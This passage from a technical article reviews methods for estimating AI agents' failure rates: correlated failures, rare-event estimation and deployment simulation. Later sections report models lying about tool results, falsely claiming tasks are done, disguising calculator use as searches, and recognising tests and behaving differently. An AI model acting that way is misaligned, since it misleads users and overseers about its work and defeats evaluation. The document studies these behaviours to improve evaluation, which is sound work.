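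Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also had different symptoms and rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Misrouting, for example, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the misrouting began. In the postmortem, it said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would start running evaluations continuously on the live service.

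### Failures concentrate on certain cases

Studies of whether agent failures are independent often mix up two questions. One is whether failures concentrate on certain cases because those cases are hard, and the evidence for concentration is strong. The other is whether attempts fail together for some other reason, such as a shared server, even after allowing for the difficulty of each case.

In the first experiment by Jain and Vedam, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 6 of 35 attempts, five of them on a single issue. If the failures had been spread at random over the seven issues, the chance of a concentration this extreme would have been less than 1 in 7,000. The weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed 11 attempts spread over five of the same issues. That spread is only slightly more uneven than chance would usually produce, so its risk of failure was closer to even across issues.

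Jain and Vedam also returned to four harder issues on which Luna had failed five times out of five. They made 40 new attempts from a clean start, with a limit of 60 model calls instead of the original 30, and 38 failed. The two successes show that five failures out of five do not mean an agent will always fail. In 20 further attempts, the software deleted the conversation if the agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, but kept the agent's changes to the files. All 20 failed, so errors left in the conversation were not enough to explain the failures.

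*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents recovering from errors. The researchers ran each of 144 continuations twice. Of the 53 that failed the first time, 49 (92%) failed again, although only 38% of all second runs failed. These counts imply a ρ of about 0.85.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation more precisely, with 64 attempts at each question in its main tests. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The repeated SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, described earlier, imply a value of about 0.77 for the setup with a 31.4% success rate, because the scores varied much less than they would if every task had the same risk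 of failure.

Estimates of ρ from only a few attempts per question are too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues call this regression to the mean. It arises because their formula uses the variance of the questions' measured averages as the variance between questions, but with T attempts per question, those averages also contain chance variation of w/T. With two attempts per case, the formula would give a ρ of about one third for an agent with the same risk on every case. Subtracting w/T from the variance of the averages before calculating ρ removes the bias.

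They also treat a ρ below 0.5 as a sign of poor reliability, which doesn't work for rare failures. Of two agents that both succeed 99% of the time, one that fails on 1% of attempts at every case has a ρ of 0, while one that always fails the same 1% of cases has a ρ of 1.

### How much retries help in practice

Retries help less than the average success rate suggests because failures concentrate on certain cases. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collects published results for three programming agents.

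| Agent | Success on one try | Tries allowed | Predicted if every task were equally hard | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent, fresh sessions | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands, fresh sessions | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| Verdent, same session | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |

Yang attributes the first two shortfalls to hard tasks and the third to contamination, in which the failed attempt stays in the history and misleads the agent. In Yang's model, the chance of success drops from 76.1% on the first try to 11.3% on each later one. Yang calculated the 11.3% from Verdent's 81.2%, which is why the model reproduces Verdent's figure almost exactly.

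Hard tasks would explain Verdent's results equally well. If 18.8% of the tasks always fail, and the agent succeeds on 93.7% of attempts at the others, it will solve 76.1% on one try and 81.2% within three, even without contamination. Retrying the failed tasks in fresh sessions would distinguish the two explanations. About 76% of those retries should succeed if contamination is the only cause, compared with about 20% if hard tasks are.

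Switching to another model may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and compared their errors. Two answers to the same question from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Between two different models, the correlation was still 0.59. Agents' failures may be less correlated than these numerical errors, but a tester shouldn't assume that a second model will succeed where the first failed.

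### Failing together on the same case

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. In one collection of runs by 17 models, about 70% of the variance in outcomes lay between model-task pairs. Across the whole of another collection, scoring each run only by its pair's failure rate ranked failed runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Within a single pair, this score cannot distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because it is the same for every run.

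The early steps of a run did little to help predict failure. After five turns, the researchers' predictors scored between about 0.49 and 0.54 within pairs on the main collections, where guessing scores 0.5. Judging by the first few steps, the failures that remain after accounting for the task therefore look much like chance. In one collection, the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only with a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

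Only 22% to 41% of the pairs in the main collections had both successes and failures, but that share depends on the number of attempts. A pair with a 1% failure rate has only a 3% chance of showing both results in three attempts. Almost all such pairs would show no failures, so the remaining 59% to 78% were not necessarily deterministic.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether attempts made together fail together. Small models answered the same set of questions 30 to 100 times, and Ali looked for groups of questions that tended to be right or wrong on the same passes through the set. When every answer had its own random seed, none of 12 tests found such a group. When all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the worked examples in the prompt, all three tests found one. Giving each attempt its own seed, as recommended earlier, therefore removes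 one source of clustering.

The negative result has limits. Ali's method could reliably detect a weak influence that affected all 173 of one model's usable questions, but it usually missed one that affected only nine of them. Ali also left out every question that a model got right more than 95% of the time, which excluded rare failures by design. Finally, Ali tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on single questions, not agents whose sessions share tools and files.

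*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often deviate from the earlier formula for pass^k, which assumes independence. The statistical tests in *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also assume independent outputs, and they assume that all cases share a single level of consistency. That second assumption is hard to reconcile with the large differences between cases in the studies above.

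*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) examined steps within a run. Over 23,392 runs, success fell faster on longer tasks than independent steps would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that persist because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But their formula assumes that any failed step ruins the task. Under that assumption, persistent errors would make success on long tasks higher than independent steps would predict, because errors concentrated in some runs leave more runs with none. A more likely explanation is that each step in the longer tasks had a higher chance of failing. The result is not evidence about whether separate attempts are independent.

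### What steadiness says about the cause

A steady rate is evidence against causes that change during the test. If the shop runs 7,000 attempts a week, it would detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% between the first week and the second about three times in four. If the results are steady, a large change in the model or the software is therefore unlikely, though a small one could go unnoticed.

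A steady failure rate doesn't show that the failures happen by chance. Bad cases can produce a steady rate if the share of customers who pay with two gift cards stays the same, and bad sessions can if the share of servers with the wrong configuration stays the same. A successful rerun doesn't prove that a failure happened by chance either. Anthropic's compiler bug had a definite cause, but a rerun with a different batch size could easily have passed.

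A failure rate can be too steady to be explained by chance. If a tester runs the same 1,000 cases every day and each has a 1% chance of failing, the daily count will average ten with a standard deviation of about three, so anything from 4 to 16 failures is ordinary. If instead the same ten cases always fail and the rest never do, the count will be exactly ten every day.

Comparing which cases failed is more informative than comparing the daily rates, and it needs no extra attempts. The same ten cases will fail each day if the failures come from bad cases, whereas two days' lists of failures will have no case in common about 90% of the time if every case is equally likely to fail. Bad sessions would also produce lists with little overlap, so if the lists differ, the tester should search the log for a server, region or software version that the failures share.

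## Estimating rates too low to count directly

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the 3/p rule. Estimating the rate with a 10% standard error takes about 100 failures, or ten million attempts, because the random error in a count of rare failures is about the square root of the count. At ten cents per attempt, that would cost a million dollars.

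Several recent methods need fewer attempts. Most of them make failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate for that increase. The studies below tested models on single replies, not agents that use tools over many steps, so the reduction in attempts may not carry over to agents.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs an altered version of the model that fails more often and gives each reply a weight. The weight of a reply y is P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is the probability that the live model would produce it and Q(y) is the probability that the altered version would. The estimated failure rate after n attempts is

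(1/n) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the replies that failed

The probability of a particular reply is the product of the model's probabilities for its successive tokens. The software calculates these token probabilities anyway, so the tester doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance.

Suppose the shop's agent can give a false confirmation in only two ways, by saying "Your refund is on its way" or "The money is on your card". The altered version says each 10% of the time.

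| | "On its way" | "On your card" |
|---|---|---|
| Live probability | 6 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Altered probability | 10% | 10% |
| Weight of each reply | 0.00006 | 0.00004 |
| Expected number in 1,000 attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 6 in a million | 4 in a million |

The total is 10 in a million, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 6%. Counting failures directly would take about 24 million attempts to reach the same precision.

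Now suppose the altered version gives the "on its way" reply in 20% of attempts but the "on your card" reply in only one in a million. The "on your card" reply will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 attempts. The estimate will then be about 6 in a million, which is 40% too low, with a 95% interval of about 5.3 to 6.7, and nothing in the results will show that a path to failure is missing.

Importance sampling is still correct on average, but only because rare, huge overestimates offset the usual underestimates. About one test in a thousand will include an "on your card" reply, which has a weight of 4 and raises the estimate to about 4,000 in a million. A tester who sees one enormous weight should therefore suspect that the altered version takes one path to failure too rarely, and should not discard the result as an outlier.

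Grader errors remain as harmful as before. Ordinary good replies have weights around 1, so wrongly flagging one of them in 1,000 attempts would add about 0.1% to the estimate, a hundred times the true rate. The tester should read every flagged reply with a large weight.

### Choosing the riskiest inputs

A tester can change the mix of inputs instead of the model. If all the failures come from one case in a hundred, testing only those cases takes a hundredth of the attempts to find the same number of failures. Choosing cases doesn't reduce the number of attempts if every case carries the same risk.

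Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this approach on school mathematics problems. Five nines means a success rate of 99.999%. They turned nine problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and tested three small models on them. Failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

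Their software finds such values with the cross-entropy method. It starts by choosing every name and number evenly, notes which versions fail, and shifts the probabilities a little toward the values that appear in the failures. Ten rounds of this produce a new mix of inputs, Q. The software then draws a fixed share λ of the inputs from the original mix, P, and the rest from Q, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 0.1. This is called defensive sampling, and it prevents the enormous weights in the example above.

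The method needed up to 156 times fewer inputs than sampling evenly to get an equally narrow interval, though most reductions were between 1 and 17 times. The standard error was typically around 1% of the estimated rate. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of inputs and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary benchmark.

These savings are probably larger than a tester of agents would get. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote of several answers was wrong, which filters out chance failures and leaves the inputs that a model nearly always gets wrong. The 156-fold saving came from using 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the same model on the same template showed almost no saving. A customer gets only one attempt, which is closest to the smallest votes in the study, where the savings ranged from none to about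 sixfold.

The researchers also reported only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in about 98 to 100 of 100 repeats. They could check this because they had already run the models on the whole set of inputs, which a tester facing an unknown rate can't do. Despite the paper's title, the method's 1% errors apply to failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. The researchers left out combinations of model and template in which failures were too rare to measure.

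### Making the model more likely to fail

Chance failures don't depend on finding a bad input, so estimating their rate efficiently means altering the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered the model. They recorded its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, averaged each set, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model wrote. To keep the importance weights stable, the steered model could write only the first part of each reply, with the original model writing the rest.

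One test of importance sampling used 313 harmful requests that safety-trained models normally refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it complied with 1.6% of them. Across 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched these direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

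The comparison can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, since that is the lowest nonzero rate that 10,000 replies can show. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000, so a request with a very low true rate entered the comparison only when chance had made its measured rate too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, with nothing independent to check them against.

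The same study shows why a precise rate for one prompt can be misleading. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but one of 25 paraphrases not intended to evade the safety training had an estimated rate of 28%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, made failures common by reversing the training that had suppressed them. In their main example, they had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak timing information, and a failure was an ordinary comparison. If p_N is a token's probability in the trained model and p_M its probability in the model before training, the amplified probability is proportional to

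p_M × (p_M / p_N)^α

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 move the model beyond the original in the opposite direction from training. At α = 4.5, 12.1% of replies failed (124 of 1,024).

The logarithm of the failure rate followed a roughly straight line over part of this range, so the method measures the rate and the slope at one point and extends the line down to α = −1. It gets the slope from the same batch of replies, because the software can calculate how quickly each failed reply's probability changes with α. For example, if the natural logarithm of the rate rises by 1.7 per unit of α, going down 5.5 units from a rate of 12.1% gives about 1 in 95,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate threefold.

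In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate needed up to about 1,000 graded replies. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batches. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. On longer functions, which could fail in several ways, it was sometimes far off because the amplified model did not fail in all of those ways.

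For still rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained an altered model to produce the event while penalizing it for straying too far from the original. They tested the method on events with independently known probabilities, down to one in a billion. For events that depended on which tokens appeared, at rates below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample weights seen in a test can't guarantee that the altered model covers paths it never sampled.

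### Splitting runs that are going wrong

Splitting methods use the original model throughout but make more attempts from partial runs that look closer to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the standard version, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a failure requires five steps, each of which follows the one before it 10% of the time, its rate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Estimating each step's rate separately takes far fewer attempts than waiting for all five steps to happen in one run.

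*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics. Suppose a tester starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few words. Two look suspicious and 98 look ordinary. The software copies the suspicious replies until there are 50, and splits their combined weight of 0.02 equally, so each has a weight of 0.0004. It also keeps 50 of the ordinary replies, chosen at random, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100 separately, and the software can pause and regroup them later. If five of the suspicious copies fail and no other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. If the tester had let the original 100 replies finish, probably none would have failed.

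The estimate is correct on average however the software decides what looks suspicious, because every continuation comes from the original model and copying preserves the total weight. A bad criterion can still make the estimate much less precise. Liu and colleagues measured how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from one opening. Grouping the partial stories by a toxicity score alone was about 0.4 times as efficient as direct sampling, because early words seldom reveal how a story will end. Grouping them first by the model's internal activations and later by the score was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

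That is a modest gain. Each run of the method used 14,336 samples, and repeated runs of the best version averaged 13 in a million with a standard deviation of 20 in a million, so a single run could easily be wrong by more than the rate itself. The reference rate of 12.4 in a million was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 21 in a million, because it came from 13 toxic stories in about a million direct samples.

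Samples from splitting can also still give accurate estimates if the definition of failure changes after the test. On a different story opening, Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of toxic and reused the old samples. Direct sampling estimated the new rate at 289 in a million, and splitting with activations gave 285 to 295. Two methods that had altered the model to find the original, narrower kind of failure gave 113 and 121, because they had concentrated on some paths to failure and neglected others, as in the refund example.

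An estimator that tends to overestimate can be preferable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. In tests on very small models, Parulekar and Liu found that their splitting method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method with an upward bias did better when underestimates counted much more heavily.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

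In an earlier paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues predicted the highest probability of a bad reply to any request in a set much larger than a tester could try. They first measured p, the probability of a bad reply, for each of 100 to 1,000 requests. Based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, they expected −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest requests to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to the larger set.

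Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a p of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has a p of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

The tests used Claude models from 2024 and mostly concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Some missed by far more than a factor of ten, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast depends heavily on which ten requests happen to be riskiest, and that the method assumes future requests will resemble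 the tested ones.

To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues criticized this approach because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. They instead tested forecasts based on their own estimates for whole replies. Using 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they accurately predicted the chance of meeting a request above a given risk in the remaining 70%. But this was a much easier test, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split would have put paraphrases of nearly every original request in both.

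### What an outside tester can use

The best-performing methods need access that vendors of hosted models rarely give.

| Method | Access it needs | Usable with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Control of the inputs, and how common each is in live use | Yes |
| Steering the model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | No |
| Reversing the training (Reichherzer and colleagues) | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | No |
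| Training an altered model (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | No |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial runs, and activations for the best version | Partly |
| Extrapolating from extremes (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many replies per request | Yes, by repeated sampling |

Most hosted services don't report token probabilities, and those that do usually report them for only a few of the most likely tokens. A team whose agent runs on a model with downloadable weights could use any of the methods that alter the model, though Reichherzer and colleagues' method also needs the version of the model from before the training.

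Splitting is the most promising of these methods for agents on hosted models, because it doesn't need token probabilities if the tester splits runs between steps rather than within a reply. A tester who controls the agent's software can save the history and database partway through a session and continue from there many times, using the replay checks described earlier.

Suppose the shop's agent misreads an order in 0.1% of sessions, and 1% of those sessions end in a false confirmation, for a total rate of 1 in 100,000. The tester runs 20,000 sessions as far as message 12, finds about 20 with a misread order and continues each of them 50 times. About 10 of the 1,000 continuations will fail. Multiplying the two measured rates gives an estimate with a standard error of roughly 40%, about the same as from 670,000 complete sessions. But the estimate covers only false confirmations that follow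 a misread order. To look for other causes, the tester also has to continue a sample of the sessions without a misread order, and failures there will be as hard to find as before.

### The limits-of-testing argument

The difficulty is older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

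t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Prior confidence in a program can shorten the test, but only by taking the place of evidence. In one example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. To conclude that the program meets this requirement, an engineer would have to believe before the test that it had a 46% chance of running for a million hours. A developer's good record adds little. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics can't solve the problem because there is too little evidence.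 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also describes such reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Importance sampling gets around part of Littlewood and Strigini's argument, which assumed that a test shows only whether the program failed. A language model also supplies the probability of each reply, so a tester with full access can find a failure in an altered model and calculate how often the original would produce it. Yang and colleagues used this method to estimate rates near one in a billion from a few hundred samples. For a known kind of chance failure on a fixed prompt, the number of attempts no longer has to grow in proportion to 1/p.

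The argument still applies to failures that nobody has found. If the altered version never takes some path to failure, only attempts from the original can reveal it. In a test of 10,000 attempts with defensive sampling at λ = 0.1, about 1,000 come from the original. If none of those 1,000 fail, the rule of three limits the combined rate of missed paths only to below about 0.3%. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the same test is therefore closer to a lower limit on the total failure rate than to an upper one. A stronger claim requires confidence that the search found every important path, the kind of prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini said testing could not supply.

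These calculations also leave out failures caused by anything outside the model's token probabilities. For example, an accurate estimate of one in a million for a correctly configured model would not have applied to the users affected by Anthropic's misrouting fault.

Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that no complex program has to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the shop, a short program could compare every refund confirmation with the payment records before the customer sees it. If the agent gives a false confirmation in 1% of sessions and the program misses one in a thousand of those, a false confirmation reaches the customer in 1 in 100,000 sessions. Testing alone could show this only if the program caught about 3,000 of the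 agent's real false confirmations without missing any, and collecting those would take 300,000 sessions, no fewer than before. The program still helps because engineers can inspect it line by line, which they can't do with a language model.

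## Carrying a test result over to live use

An agent's failure rate can be measured precisely in a test and still differ from its failure rate with customers. The test may contain a different mix of requests, its tools may behave differently from the real ones, or the model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

### Correcting for the mix of requests

Testers often add risky cases because these reveal faults sooner. Suppose refunds on split deliveries make up 2% of the shop's live requests but half of its test cases.

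| Request | Share of live requests | Attempts in the test | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on a split delivery | 2% | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Everything else | 98% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

The test's overall failure rate is 205 in 10,000, or 2.05%. To estimate the live rate, the tester multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of live requests and adds the results:

0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.178%

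The unweighted rate was more than eleven times too high. As in importance sampling, the correction weights each split-delivery attempt by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and every other attempt by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.044 percentage points, nearly all of it from the five failures among ordinary requests. Drawing 10,000 requests at random from live use would have given 0.042. Testing extra split deliveries produced a good estimate for those cases but didn't make the overall estimate more precise. The best plan for estimating the overall rate would put only about 11% of the attempts into split deliveries, which would lower the standard error to 0.035.

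Each group's share of live requests has to be current. If split deliveries rise to 4% of requests in December, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.26% with no change in the agent. The test also has to include every group. If 1% of live requests are in Spanish and the test has none, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.18% to 1.18%. Reweighting can't correct a difference within a group. If every split delivery in the test has two parcels and some customers' orders have six, the 4% failure rate measured for split deliveries may be wrong for live use.

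### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI starts from real conversations, so it doesn't have to construct a mix. In this method, which it calls deployment simulation, researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). This resembles the unedited replay described earlier, except that a different model continues the conversation.

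An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehavior. For each known kind, a model grader with fixed instructions measures how often it occurs, and that rate becomes the forecast. After release, the same graders score live conversations with the new model. Using the same graders before and after release keeps the comparison fair, but both rates include uncorrected grader errors.

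The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool results or producing hateful content. They filed a first set of forecasts before the release and a revised set on April 20, 2026, after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

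### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with live rates across 60 combinations of behavior and release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The simulation was also good at predicting which behaviors would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any version and so couldn't show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was correct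 in 20 and the usual test in 16.

But assuming that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the simulation did, with much less work. This assumption was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation's correlation with the live rates is also less impressive than it looks. Those rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that puts common behaviors above rare ones will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the old rates.

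Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

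The simulation probably helps most with new kinds of failure, which have no previous rate to reuse. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they audited a simulation of that release. But this is only one example, the behavior was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. Rarer failures may never appear in a simulation. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

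### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment again after its release, using its own live conversations. The model and the conversations then matched live use, so any remaining difference came from the environment. The original simulation used the same environment but GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing the two runs shows the effect of the change in conversations.

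Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the new run gives 20 and the live rate is 60. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 3, for a total error of a factor of 6. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect this was mainly because the simulation ran the model with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected.

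Before it has a new agent to test, the shop can run its current agent in the test environment on recent live conversations and compare the failure rate with the live one. If the two rates differ, the test's forecast for a new agent will probably be wrong too.

### Simulating the tools

Tools make a realistic replay harder because an agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and accounts as they were at the time. Giving an untested agent the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a wrong refund.

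Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by programming agents inside OpenAI. The simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only network services.

A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so the result partly reflects that tuning. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates with simulated tools and in real use, which is a better check of the simulator.

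Even a convincing simulator can hide a rare failure. If a simulator had no example of the exchange tool rejecting an order paid for with two gift cards, it would probably report a successful exchange, and the test would miss the failure. For a shop with a few well-understood tools, a copy of the real software with a restored database is safer than a model's simulation of it.

### Using public conversations

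Outside testers usually can't see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. When the researchers compared two models on one kind of misbehavior, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better in live use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

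*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion article, covers five models and 19 kinds of misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, but not to show that a fix has halved a rate.

In the six categories most relevant to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Someone testing a customer-service agent from outside the company would do better to write cases based on its published policies and known complaints, and to say that any figure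 for how often those cases occur in live use is a guess.

### When a model recognizes a test

Conventional tests are easy for a model to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from a test, it labeled 99% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. For open models in agent scenarios, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the setting looked. A strange request from a simulated customer is therefore more likely to reveal a test than the format of the order numbers.

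A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently when it does. The simplest way to check whether knowing about a test changes a model's behavior is to tell it that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested.

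Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests in Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes its finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary tests slightly underestimate those failures. Alternatively, suspicion may help the model notice misuse in real conversations too, in which case suppressing it makes the test less realistic.

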